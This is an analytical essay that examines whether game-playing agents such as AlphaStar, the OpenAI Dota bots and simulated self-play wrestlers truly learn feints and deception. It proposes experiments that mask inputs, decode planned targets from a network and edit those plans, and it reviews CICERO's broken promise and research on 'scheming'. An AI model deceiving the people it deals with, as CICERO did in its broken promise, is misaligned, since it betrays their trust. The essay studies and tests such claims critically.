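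The human opponents can report what they themselves believed, which commentators cannot do for them. If MaNa had said that he moved his army north because he expected the attack there, that would have been direct evidence of a false belief. The remarks that DeepMind published include no such statement. TLO said that the agent showed him strategies he had not thought of, and MaNa said that it had a "very human style of gameplay". MaNa added that he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

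TLO also became a consultant to the project and co-authored the *Nature* paper, so he knows AlphaStar better but is less independent of DeepMind. In his statement there, he describes a weakness of the October version, which did not always catch everything when he did several things at once.

### Other explanations of the wins

Park and colleagues credit feints with part of AlphaStar's success, but observers at the time had other explanations, mostly about its control of units.

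DeepMind said that the January agents averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted after about a third of a second. It later added that the way TLO used his keyboard inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. DeepMind also conceded that AlphaStar's actions might be more precise. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* argues that this precision undermines the idea that AlphaStar out-thought anybody. AI Impacts likewise treats AlphaStar's speed and its view of the map as obstacles to a fair comparison with humans. These advantages also reduce the need for decoys, because an agent that sees and commands two attacks at once can make both real, whereas a human would have to neglect one.

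DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions and denied that click rate, reaction time or the wider view explained them. Its main evidence was that an agent restricted to a camera became almost as strong in the internal rankings. MaNa beat a camera agent in the live game, but DeepMind had trained that agent for only seven days, so the result is weak evidence. Experiments with the later version give DeepMind some support. In the smaller training setup, agents under the normal speed limit reached 1,540 points, while agents with no limit reached 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have refined small-scale control instead of learning varied strategies. However, these experiments tested the October design, and the January agents had looser limits throughout.

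Unfamiliarity is another explanation. The AI researcher Vanessa Volz told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar sometimes used strategies the professionals did not know, such as building an unusual number of one unit, and that they had trouble reacting. She was therefore unsure whether AlphaStar had been "out-thinking or rather out-surprising" them. Even without a decoy, a surprised player has false expectations and may well put an army in the wrong place, which is also the visible result of a successful feint.

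DeepMind made surprise more likely by drawing the agents for the matches from a mixture of strategies and not using the same agent twice. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind's AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder* recounts that TLO adjusted to the first agent's usual moves and then faced agents with different tendencies. His expectations were wrong because DeepMind had changed his opponent. A feint in one January game would therefore be evidence about only one of several agents, and the claim "AlphaStar feints" would be too broad.

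AlphaStar may have used feints, but its wins are poor evidence that it did, because a program with the same control and unusual strategies could have won those games without decoys.

### What a check of the replays would take

DeepMind released replays of all 11 games AlphaStar played against TLO and MaNa, and later of every game it played online in the October study. Anyone can therefore use the replays to check a claim that AlphaStar feinted.

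A useful check would define the pattern before anyone opened a replay: a small force comes within sight of one base while a larger force waits out of sight near another, the defenders move towards the small force, and the larger force attacks within a set time. Reviewers would mark every instance without knowing which player was AlphaStar or who won. They would also count the attacks that AlphaStar abandoned, and do both counts for its human opponents. If the pattern appeared about as often as chance movements of two armies would produce it, it would need little further explanation.

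The October games would allow a better test of the learning claim, because DeepMind entered three stages of the same program. It played 90 games with agents that had only imitated humans, 180 with agents from the middle of the league and 90 with the final agents. If the imitating agents already feinted as often as the final ones, AlphaStar had copied the tactic. A steep rise in feints across the stages would suggest that winning had reinforced it. Reviewers would have to allow for the stronger agents' stronger opponents, who may leave fewer openings for a decoy or fall for it less often. The January record, with 11 games, is too small to support anything beyond the existence claim.

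Replays alone can't show whether feints helped AlphaStar win. To test this, researchers could restore a game to the moment before the decoy set out, keep the decoy at home, and play the position out many times to see how far the chance of winning fell. They would need the trained network, but Vinyals and colleagues list only pseudocode, details of the architecture and the human replays in their statement on code, not trained agents. DeepMind itself could have run the test, since it used around 20 million games in the experiments on AlphaStar's components alone.

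### A bait in Dota 2

OpenAI gave a more specific account of a misleading tactic in *Dota 2*. Each player in the game controls one hero, and waves of weaker computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march on the enemy base. The full game has five players on each side, but in August 2017 OpenAI presented a bot for one-on-one matches at The International, the game's championship.

OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), includes the sentence "Agents must learn to plan, attack, trick, and deceive their opponents." This describes what the game demands of any player and is not a finding about what the bot did. OpenAI then lists what its bot had learned, which was to predict where others would move, improvise in unfamiliar situations and influence the opponent's creeps, but does not list deceiving people.

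The limited finding comes from a second post, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later. The team recalls testing a new version of the bot on the Wednesday of the tournament. It lost a lot of health against the first wave, and the team considered going back to an earlier version. Then they noticed that it played superbly afterwards, and concluded that it had been "baiting the other bots to be aggressive towards it".

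A bait of this kind signals an opportunity, and an opponent who takes it ends up worse off. It is neither a feint nor a bluff, but it may still cause the opponent to believe falsely that attacking now is advantageous.

Two features of the training make this better evidence than anything published about AlphaStar. First, the bot learned by self-play without imitating human games, so it cannot have copied the tactic from people. OpenAI did give it a little "coaching", such as a list of permitted item combinations, but reports no instruction to bait. Second, OpenAI rewarded the bot for health as well as for winning. Sacrificing health therefore reduced the bot's reward, and training should have removed the habit unless it gained more reward than it lost.

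The bot might also have been playing the first wave badly, as the team at first suspected. OpenAI writes that further self-play "fixed the issue, as the bot learned to counter the baiting strategy". Further self-play should remove a lure once opponents stop falling for it, but it should also remove an ordinary mistake, so the disappearance alone does not show which it was. Data on how often the other bot attacked after the loss of health, and on who won the exchange, would settle this, but OpenAI published neither. The report is short, but it comes from people who could watch the training and had no obvious reason to invent the episode, since they treated the behaviour as a fault. That makes the existence and learning claims more likely, though an informal anecdote is not enough to establish them.

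The baiting also contributed nothing to the bot's most impressive result. Before the bot played Arteezy, one of the best players in the world, that afternoon, OpenAI replaced its play in the first wave with that of Monday's version. The combined bot won 10–0. Citing the bait to explain this result would confuse two versions of the bot from the same day, which is the same kind of mistake as confusing AlphaStar's versions.

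Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told the audience at the championship that the bot had "learned to bait and learned to exploit other people who bait", according to Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players*. His remark agrees with the blog post, but it comes from the same team in the same week and probably refers to the same episode. It is also broader, because the post describes bots baiting other bots during training, whereas his audience had just watched a human professional lose.

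As in StarCraft, a person misled the program in a well-described case. The professional Pajkatt beat Monday's version of the bot by baiting it into a fight and then healing himself with items, including a magic wand bought unusually early. OpenAI explains that the bot was generally good at predicting who would win a fight but had never played against an opponent with an early wand. Its developers added the early wand to the permitted items, and the bot could then train against it. A player also tried to distract the bot with a courier, the unit that carries a hero's items, but this failed.

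Another episode from that week shows how easily an observer can misread a program's purpose. The professional player Sumail noticed that the bot had learned to cast one of its attacks from out of the opponent's sight. A commentator might have called this stealth. OpenAI traced it to a game rule its own team had not known. A magic wand gains a charge when its owner sees an enemy use an ability, so casting out of sight denies the opponent a little healing. The habit helped the bot regardless of what the opponent believed about its position.

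### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's later system for the full game, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that its style of play is "difficult to analyze rigorously", and instead describe it through the kind of comments human players made. According to those comments, the system relied on large group fights, moved heroes across the map more often than people do, and attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking. This description includes no fakes or baits.

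Either of the last two habits could lead people to report trickery. A hero that shows itself on one side of the map and then fights on the other looks like a decoy, and a wounded hero that turns and wins looks like bait. Both may just be efficient play by a team that reacts in about a fifth of a second and doesn't stick to the usual positions. Berner and colleagues add that the reward function probably influenced the style, since it rewarded things like kills and resources as well as winning.

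Over four days in April 2019, OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, a figure that includes 3,140 games the human teams abandoned. The account of its playing style doesn't include a similar count for any tactic. OpenAI published full replays of the match against the champions, so anyone claiming that the system faked a particular move there could at least cite the game and the minute.

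## What experiments on self-play agents can show about a feint

A feint and an abandoned attack can look identical in a match record. Researchers who have the trained agents can tell the two apart by rerunning the position with one thing changed. For example, they can hide the decoy from the defender and see whether the defender still leaves the southern base. They can also search the attacker's network for signs that the southern base was the target from the start.

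Experiments on self-play agents would establish that an apparent feint is real if they showed that the defender responded to the decoy, that this response helped the real attack, and that before the defender moved, the agent was already going to make that attack. Nobody appears to have shown all of this for any one trained agent, but several experiments have shown part of it.

### Simulated wrestlers and penalty kicks

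Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained agents with simulated humanoid and four-legged bodies to compete in pairs. In sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. In a penalty shoot-out, one agent kicks a ball and the other defends the goal. Agents gained 1,000 points for winning and lost 1,000 for losing. For about the first 10–15% of training, they also earned points for basic skills such as staying upright. They received no reward for misleading an opponent and had no human games to imitate, so any fakes would be better evidence for the learning claim than AlphaStar's.

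The evidence that the agents feinted comes from watching videos. Bansal and colleagues write that the kicker moved quickly left and right near the ball "to fool the defender". They also describe a sumo run in which one agent learned to charge and its opponent tried to fool it by stepping aside at the edge of the ring. They inferred these purposes from the movements, much as a match commentator would. The kicker's shuffle might just be footwork to line itself up, since the ball started in varying places. The sidestep is a dodge that needs no false belief to work, because a charging wrestler can track its opponent perfectly and still be moving too fast to stop.

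What the researchers measured was different:

- Agents that moved on to the pure contest reward beat agents that kept earning points for basic skills throughout, in comparisons of 800 games each. Without the switch, kickers learned to carry the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which a well-trained defender easily stopped.
- Humanoid wrestlers that trained only against the newest version of their opponent won 25% of their games against differently trained wrestlers. Those that met versions from the whole later half of training won 63%.
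- A humanoid trained in sumo stayed up for 372 steps on average in the weakest simulated wind, against 179 for one trained only to walk. In the strongest wind the figures were 123 and 95.

The wind test shows that a skill learned in competition can carry over to another task, but that skill was balance, and none of the numbers measures faking.

After very long training, agents became good at beating their own training partners but did worse against others. A shuffle that beats a defender in the videos may therefore exploit that defender's habit, and would then fail against a defender from another run. Bansal and colleagues trained three agents together as a pool, which reduced this problem for the humanoids but made little difference for the four-legged bodies. They could have tested the kicker's fake by matching the kicker with unfamiliar defenders, recording which way each one moved after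 the shuffle, and comparing the goals scored with and without it.

In the wind test, the researchers replaced the agent's information about its opponent with zeros. Doing the same to the goalkeeper would have shown whether the kicker's movements worked because the goalkeeper saw them.

### The masking test

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, ran a test of this kind on agents released by Bansal and colleagues. They froze one agent as the victim and trained a new opponent against it, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The opponent trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victim had.

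In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the new opponent won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues masked the opponent by giving the runner's network a fixed opponent position, typical of the start of a game, instead of the real one. The opponent still behaved by the same rules as before.

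| Opponent | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Contorted opponent | 86% | About 1% |

The runner wins less often when an ordinary blocker is hidden from it. But hiding the contorted opponent almost guarantees the runner a win, so the opponent's tactic must work through what the runner sees.

A feint should produce the same reversal. In the two-base game, hiding a real northern attack from the defender would help the attacker, but hiding a decoy would hurt the attacker because the defending army would have no reason to leave the south.

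But a tactic can pass this test without being a feint. A defender who falls for a feint draws a sensible conclusion from a move that resembles a real attack. The runner receives the true position of its opponent's limbs, and it is hard to say what false belief it forms. It seems to malfunction instead.

Gleave and colleagues' recordings of the victims' networks suggest a way to tell these cases apart. The researchers fitted a statistical model to a victim's internal activity against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how typical the victim's activity was against other opponents. The trained adversary produced the least typical activity, slightly less typical even than an opponent moving at random. While the decoy is advancing, a feint should instead produce typical activity in the defender's network, much like that at the start of a real attack.

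Strange movement alone did not explain the wins, because opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the runner. In sumo, where falling loses the game immediately, the trained opponent knelt in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The same approach won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did, so its success depended heavily on the victim.

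Retraining the runner against the contorted opponent cut that opponent's win rate to around 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new opponents against the retrained runner. The new opponents won at least as often as the original had, but by lying where the runner would trip over them. Masking the runner's view of its opponent should distinguish the two tactics, since the runner can trip over an opponent it cannot see.

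### Reading the next target from the network

Masking can show how a tactic affects the defender, but not what the attacker was going to do next. Berner and colleagues raise this problem for OpenAI Five when they ask whether the agent is planning to attack a tower or just dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for the answer in the agent's hidden state, the set of numbers that its network carries from one moment to the next as a memory. They trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict future events from these numbers. The events included which enemy buildings a hero would attack, where it would go, and whether it would soon kill or die. The decoders learned to match a target score:

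yₜ = max(γ · yₜ₊₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The target is 1 just before the event and shrinks the further away the event is. OpenAI Five took between seven and eight steps a second, so the target is about 0.6 a minute beforehand and 0.37 two minutes beforehand. If no attack is coming, it stays near 0.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games and report evidence that the agents planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The decoders could predict attacks further in advance when they used hidden states from later in OpenAI Five's training.

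They also ran the decoders on the games against OG, the world champions. In the second game, the decoder predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map, and the team approached it 27 seconds later. By then the decoder was also predicting an attack on another tower, at the left of the enemy base. After 36 more seconds an enemy hero came to defend, and the decoder stopped predicting that the attack would continue. These predictions suggest that the threat was real and that the defender's arrival ended it, although someone who saw the team threaten a tower, draw a defender and give up might well call it a feint.

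The same method could test a suspected feint in the two-base game if the decoder is applied when the small force is visible in the north and the defending army has not yet moved. If the agent is feinting, the decoder should already show an attack on the southern base and little sign of one on the northern base. If the agent is making a real attack that it will later abandon, the decoder should show the northern target first and the southern one only after the defenders arrive. Raiman and colleagues report no such test, and nobody appears to have published one for OpenAI Five or AlphaStar.

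Even an imperfect decoder would help. In the earlier hypothetical, a commentator called 26 advances feints and was right about 8. Suppose a decoder shows the southern target early in 80% of feints and 10% of abandoned attacks, and its mistakes are unrelated to the commentator's. On average, it would confirm 6.4 of the 8 real feints and 1.8 of the 18 others. About 78% of the confirmed reports would be correct, compared with 31% of the commentator's original reports.

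The main difficulty is that a decoder can predict an attack without detecting a plan. The hidden state contains a lot of information about the game, and an expert with the same information could often guess which tower the agent would attack next. Raiman and colleagues do not compare their decoders with a predictor that sees only the state of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained simple decoders to predict, for each square, which way the agent would later push a box from it. Decoders trained on the network's activations did far better than decoders trained only on the board.

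They then changed the plan inside the network. In levels with a short and a long route, they added numbers to the agent's internal state that stood for "never step here" along the short route and for the first step of the long one. When they did this in the last layer of the network, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they added random numbers of similar size. A matching experiment with the boxes' routes worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random numbers. The agent was therefore using the plan the decoders had found.

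The Sokoban agent had no opponent to mislead, but this kind of editing would be a strong test of a feint by a StarCraft agent. Researchers could erase the planned southern attack from the agent's network and see whether it still sent the small force north. If the force stayed at home, the agent had been sending it to help the southern attack. If the force still marched north, the move was either a habit or a real attack.

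### Feints by design

Liu and Peng instead built feints into their agents. They made a simulated boxing game from 22 recorded movements, such as punches and hooks, and wrote a procedure that creates fake punches by cutting a punch short and running it backwards to the starting position. When a boxer has a valuable attack available that would probably fail, the program selects that attack, then chooses a fake that leads into it. It simulates the combination for a few steps, and the boxer feints if the combination scores better than its normal play.

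Liu and Peng tried this with four learning algorithms, in one-on-one and three-on-three fights. Only one boxer in each fight could feint, and it ended up earning clearly more than its opponents and, in the larger fights, more than its teammates. Their graphs have no error bars and they did not release their code, so the size of the gain is uncertain. With one of the algorithms, the boxer in the same position also tended to be ahead in the comparison fights without feints.

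Their results suggest that feints help agents in this game. They do not show that agents discover feints, because the agents were given the fake punches and learned only when to use them and for how long. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish agents whose developers build deception into the training objective from agents that develop it without being rewarded for it.

Even the finding about reward has another possible explanation. Unlike the others, the feinting boxer had an additional network and could simulate the next few steps before acting. Looking ahead might have helped it even without feints. A fairer comparison would have given another boxer the same simulation and a set of ordinary combinations instead of feints.

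Liu and Peng also argue that existing learning methods do not capture feints well, because a feint takes active planning. If they are right, feints should be uncommon in ordinary self-play, contrary to the impression the surveys give. But they do not report looking for feints among the boxers that trained without the ready-made fakes, which would have directly tested their claim about learning methods.

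Liu and Peng's appendix includes an AlphaStar experiment that a hasty reader could misread. They took an existing set of 888 StarCraft policies, added feints as new policies, and measured how varied the play became and how hard it was to exploit. Players with feints were about half as exploitable when measured with Liu and Peng's own reward formula, which includes a bonus for variety. The experiment did not examine whether AlphaStar had ever feinted on its own.

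### Experiments since 2025

Newer studies of self-play agents still tend to measure wins and give examples of tactics. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent to play Generals.io, an online strategy game with a fog of war. The agent learned by imitating 16,320 games involving strong players, then improved through 36 hours of self-play and reached the top 25 of the one-against-one ranking. They write, under the heading "Feints and Sidesteps", that the agent makes movements "not seen even by the top players".

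Straka and Schmid point readers to four replays, which is more than the surveys offer for AlphaStar. If top players don't make the movements shown in them, the agent probably did not copy those movements. But Straka and Schmid chose the replays as examples, and they do not define a feint, count how often the agent makes one or measure how opponents respond.

Their agent would suit an experiment because one of its inputs marks the squares that the opponent is known to have seen. The agent could use this information to place a decoy where the opponent will notice it. Researchers could blank out this input and see whether the apparent feints become rarer while ordinary attacks continue.

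*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a feint towards one flank can mask a real attack elsewhere. Like OpenAI's sentence about what *Dota 2* players must learn, this describes the game's strategy and is not evidence that an agent feinted.

In humanoid boxing, *RoboStriker* (2026) likewise measures win rates in a tournament between differently trained boxers, but only uses snapshots to illustrate tactics such as slipping a punch and countering. A later version adds a hit score, on which the full system reached 0.685 against 0.420 for its closest rival. The hit score is closer to a measure of tactics than a win rate is, but a boxer can also land more punches by being faster or better balanced.

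### A protocol for AlphaStar

These experiments can be combined into a test for AlphaStar that would start with the replay check described earlier and add the changes that require access to the trained agent.

1. Define the manoeuvre before looking. *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) distinguishes exaggeration, in which an attacker moves towards a fake goal, from ambiguity, in which it approaches two possible goals at once. Only exaggeration fits the definition of a feint, so an army that waits halfway between two bases should not count. Liu and Peng's boxing examples show why the time limit matters: the follow-up fails if it lands while the opponent is still guarding, and also if the fake lasts so long that the opponent strikes first.

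2. Count feints and abandoned attacks by both players, as in the replay check.

3. Compare the opponent's response to decoys with its response to real attacks of the same size, and with its movements when nothing is approaching. As *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) points out, one cannot study the deception of an opponent without some model of what the opponent believes. That paper uses opponents who expect past play to continue. In a small attack-and-defence game, *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) can calculate the belief exactly at every step, down to a 53–47 split between two possible targets. Nobody can do that in StarCraft, but a defender who treats a decoy just like a real attack is acting as though it believed in one.

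4. Block the opponent's view of the decoy. The small force stays in the game, but the defender's network no longer receives it. Both versions should start from the same saved position and run many times. Researchers should then do the same with real attacks, since hiding any force changes the game.

5. Probe the agent's plan before the defender reacts, with a predictor that sees only the game as a comparison. Then erase the planned southern attack from the network and see whether the small force still sets out.

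The results should separate a planned feint from a real attack that the agent later abandons:

| Check | Planned feint | Abandoned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's response to the small force | Moves north | Moves north |
| Small force hidden from the defender | Attacker does worse | Attacker does no worse, and may do better |
| Target decoded before the defender moves | South | North |
| Southern attack erased from the plan | Small force stays at home | Small force still goes |

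An agent with a fixed habit of sending a decoy would show some of the results in each column. Hiding its decoy would make it less successful, and its network might even represent the southern attack in advance, but erasing that representation might not stop it from sending the decoy. An agent that passed every check might still represent only the defender's movements and not the defender's belief.

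The released replays are enough to begin the first three steps. Blocking the view and probing the plan require the trained agent, and the defender must also be a program, because nobody can change what a human player saw in a finished game. DeepMind is therefore best placed to finish the test on AlphaStar. Other researchers could try it with fewer resources in Generals.io, using the environment Straka and Schmid have published, or on the kicker and goalkeeper agents that Bansal and colleagues released in 2017.

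## Whether a learned tactic can be read as an intention to deceive

A game-playing program marches an army up to an enemy base in the north. The defender's army comes to meet it, and the attackers turn back. A minute later, a second force destroys the defender's southern base. A replay shows these events, but at least four explanations of the program's behaviour fit them.

The program may be copying people. Human players make this manoeuvre, so a network trained on their games will reproduce it in similar positions. If the program is copying, the manoeuvre should appear before any reinforcement learning, about as often as it does in the human games. It should also keep features that help only against humans. For example, people attack in two places partly because a human opponent can look at only one of them at a time, and a copying program would keep doing so against an opponent that watches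 the whole map.

The march may have been a real attack that stopped looking worthwhile when the defenders arrived. If so, the army should attack whenever the defenders stay away, and it should be large enough to destroy the base. An agent planning a feint might also take an undefended base, so the size of the army is the better clue. A force too weak to destroy an undefended base was probably sent for some other purpose.

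The march north may be a habit that training preserved because it tended to win. If so, the agent would march north even when doing so could no longer mislead anybody, such as when a scout had just found the southern force or the defender had ignored the last three marches.

If the agent instead plans to mislead, its march should depend on what the defender has seen and is likely to conclude. It should send the army where a scout will notice it, and skip the march if the defender already knows about the southern force. Against a defender who treats every visible march as a decoy, it should make the visible march the real attack.

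We would not expect that reversal if the feint were only a habit or an abandoned attack, but good imitation might produce it. People who feint consider what their opponents know, so a network that copies them well will feint where they would. The reversal is therefore strong evidence of planning only in positions unlike any in the recordings or in training, such as games on a new map where one side can see through the fog.

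Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Park and colleagues point out that CICERO cannot simply have changed its mind, because the plan with Germany came first. AlphaStar sent no messages, so there is no comparable record of what it was going to do before its opponent reacted, and an apparent feint could have been a real attack that it abandoned.

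### A buyer who hides a preference

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) contrasts model-free deception, which an agent learns by trial and error, with model-based deception, which targets another agent's reasoning. It studies the model-based kind in a small game between a buyer and a seller.

The buyer stands between an apple and an orange. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, and so do their distances. The buyer first takes one fruit and gains its value minus the distance walked. The seller, who knows the distances but not the values, watches this choice and sets prices for a second purchase. The prices also add up to 10, and the buyer gains the value of the second fruit minus its price.

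Suppose an orange is worth 9 and lies 8 steps away, while an apple is worth 1 and lies 2 steps away. A naive buyer takes the orange. The seller reasons that nobody would walk 8 steps for an orange worth less than 8, and charges 8 for the next orange.

A buyer who can predict this reasoning takes the apple instead. The seller now concludes that the apple is worth somewhere between 2 and 10. At an apple price of p, the seller's expected income is

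p(10 − p)/8 + (10 − p)(p − 2)/8,

where the first term covers buyers who choose the apple and the second covers those who choose the orange. This is highest at p = 5.5, so the orange now costs only 4.5.

| | Takes the orange first | Takes the apple first |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the first fruit | 9 − 8 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Price of the orange afterwards | 8 | 4.5 |
| Gain from buying the orange | 1 | 4.5 |
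| Total | 2 | 3.5 |

These sums leave out the random element that Alon and colleagues add to the buyers' choices, but the ruse is the one they describe. The buyer values a first choice a as

r(a) − d(a) + E[r(i) − m(i, a)],

where r is a fruit's value, d its distance, i the fruit bought later and m(i, a) the price the seller will ask for it after seeing a. Liu and Peng's sum for a feint contained no term for what the opponent believes. Here the seller's belief enters through the price, because the buyer works out m by simulating the seller's inference.

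The buyer receives no reward for deceiving. It deceives because it maximises the value it gets from fruit and has a model of the seller. So we cannot infer that a feint by AlphaStar would be model-free just because its training rewarded only winning.

A more sophisticated seller knows the trick, so when the apple is close, it learns nothing from seeing the buyer take it and prices the two fruits equally. A buyer who anticipates this scepticism still mostly behaves like the buyer who expected a trusting seller, because the sceptic would charge heavily for any fruit the buyer had walked a long way to get. Similarly, in the reversal test for StarCraft, an agent may model a suspicious opponent correctly and still find that its old move is the best one available. The absence of a reversal would therefore be only weak evidence against planning, though a reversal would be good evidence for it.

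Alon and colleagues also distinguish hiding from misleading, which the StarCraft example tends to blur. They measure hiding by how much the buyer's first choice reveals about the buyer's tastes (the mutual information between the two), and misleading by how far the buyer's behaviour departs from what the seller assumes. An army that wandered at random would reveal little about its target, but it would not lead the defender to any particular wrong base.

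Alon and colleagues built the reasoning about other agents into the buyer and seller, so their game does not show that training produces model-based deception. Such reasoning also takes a lot of computation, because the number of planning problems grows exponentially with the number of levels of "what you think I think". By one estimate, people manage 1.6 levels on average. A program that acts several times a second could hardly reason this way explicitly in a game as large as StarCraft.

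Alon and colleagues class the ruses of CICERO and of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as model-free, because neither system has an explicit model of its opponent. By the same reasoning, AlphaStar's ruses would be model-free too. But that inference is based on how the developers built the system, and a network can learn things they did not build in. Bush and colleagues examined a Sokoban agent that had no explicit model of its puzzle, yet they found plans inside it and changed its behaviour by editing them. AlphaStar's network could likewise have learned to represent what an opponent expects, although its design makes habit the more likely explanation for its ruses.

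### The objections of May 2024

When *Patterns* published the survey, five academics commented on it in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving*. Three doubted, in different ways, that "deception" was the right description.

Michael Rovatsos, professor of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, said that AI systems optimise their behaviour using every available option and "have no concept of deceiving or any intention to do so". For AlphaStar, this is as hard to support as the description "secretly planning", because a replay is no better evidence that a network lacks a concept than that it has one. His stronger point is that the rules of poker and *Diplomacy* allow bluffing and betrayal, and human players know that they might be deceived. That is a good reason not to treat a feint as misconduct or as a sign of how an assistant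 will behave. It does not count against the existence or learning claims, and Rovatsos seems to accept both when he says that designers can prevent deception only by removing it as an option.

Daniel Chavez Heras, who lectures in digital culture at King's College London, argued that the systems were performing as designed, because their designers had trained them for settings where deceit can be an advantage. He also considered the people who set a system's goals to be part of the system. He asked whether the program trained to win at *Diplomacy*, poker or StarCraft was more deceptive than the company that said it would not lie to win. The question suits CICERO better than AlphaStar, because Meta had presented CICERO as honest. Performing as designed doesn't settle whether a system intends to deceive, since a decoy duck and a hired swindler both do what someone else wanted, but only the swindler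 intends the deception.

Harin Sellahewa, a dean at the University of Buckingham, questioned whether the systems had acted intentionally, "with the level of conscious awareness", when human programmers had defined what counted as success. The intentional definition doesn't require conscious awareness. Under the causal test that Ward and colleagues propose, for instance, intention depends only on what an agent would have done if the outcome were guaranteed. Sellahewa also noted that although most of the survey's sources were peer-reviewed, some were interviews, news articles and opinions. This second point weakens the AlphaStar case more, because the evidence for its feints is a news article.

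Anthony Cohn, professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, defended the survey. He warned against attributing human qualities to machines, as users did in the 1960s with Eliza, a simple rule-based chatbot, but thought Park and colleagues had been careful to avoid this. He found their case convincing because their definition of deception doesn't require intention, and he thought it "entirely unsurprising" that systems had learned to lie in games where deception is part of good play.

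This answers Rovatsos and Sellahewa on the definition. But "lie" is too strong a word for a feint, and nobody has documented that AlphaStar's opponents formed a false belief.

### Functionalism, and what it would take

In their appendix, Park and colleagues offer a second argument for readers who insist that deception requires beliefs and goals. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system and not by what the system is made of. They point out that mammals, birds and octopuses can all feel pain, although their brains differ greatly. They also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which someone replaces your neurons one at a time with circuits that do the same job. You would presumably go on having beliefs. On this view, a program doesn't need a brain to want something, and it probably doesn't need consciousness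 either.

One version of functionalism holds that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. According to the appendix, we have good reason to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when we cannot explain its behaviour well without them.

We can apply that standard to the army in the north. Suppose we say that the agent wants to win and believes the defender will mistake the march for a real attack. This attribution is justified if it correctly predicts that the agent will stop marching once the defender knows the march is a feint. But if the agent marches six minutes into every game regardless of what the defender knows, the rule "it marches at six minutes" predicts just as much and assumes far less.

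So functionalism removes the objection that a machine could not have intentions at all, but it does not show that AlphaStar has any. The appendix also mentions a stricter school, the representationalists, who would require internal states that stand for things in the world and cause the system's behaviour. Even a full set of behavioural experiments would not satisfy them.

Park and colleagues argue that society can respond to AI deception without waiting for philosophers to settle whether AI systems intend to deceive. This argument works if the response depends only on the functional definition of deception. It is weaker when a description of a system already assumes that the system has, or lacks, such an intention.

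### "Pretend", "secretly" and "no intention"

The survey's AlphaStar passages can be checked against its own definition word by word.

The word "pretend" implies more than the functional definition does. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object to the same word in a study of language models, where it appears in some form 137 times. They describe pretence as keeping an imagined situation in mind alongside the real one, without confusing the two. For AlphaStar to pretend in this sense, its network would have to represent both the attack it was displaying and the attack it was going to make, and the functional definition does not require it to represent either.

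"Secretly" is ambiguous. The fog hides the southern force whatever the agent does, so in one sense every unseen army in StarCraft is secret. If the word means that the agent made an effort to stay hidden, there should be signs of it, such as a detour around an enemy lookout, but the survey mentions none.

"No intention of launching an attack there" is the most interesting phrase, because the definition does need to exclude real attacks, which would have deceived nobody even if later abandoned. But it can exclude them without mentioning intentions, by requiring that the army would have turned back even if no defenders had come.

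A description that kept to the definition might say that AlphaStar regularly sent units towards bases it was not going to attack, that its opponents moved their armies to intercept those units, and that its real attacks then met less resistance. This is less vivid than "secretly planning", but it shows how much someone would have to count before asserting it.

### The comparison with ape language

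Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticize more than the use of a single word. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

The ape sign-language projects began well. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The gorilla Koko learned more than 1,000. But the researchers lived with the animals, interpreted the signs themselves and wrote down the most impressive ones. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for the same success with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every exchange and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, made up of "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in various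 orders. A chimpanzee that had learned to keep signing until food arrived would have produced much the same signs. The projects lost their funding after Terrace published his analysis.

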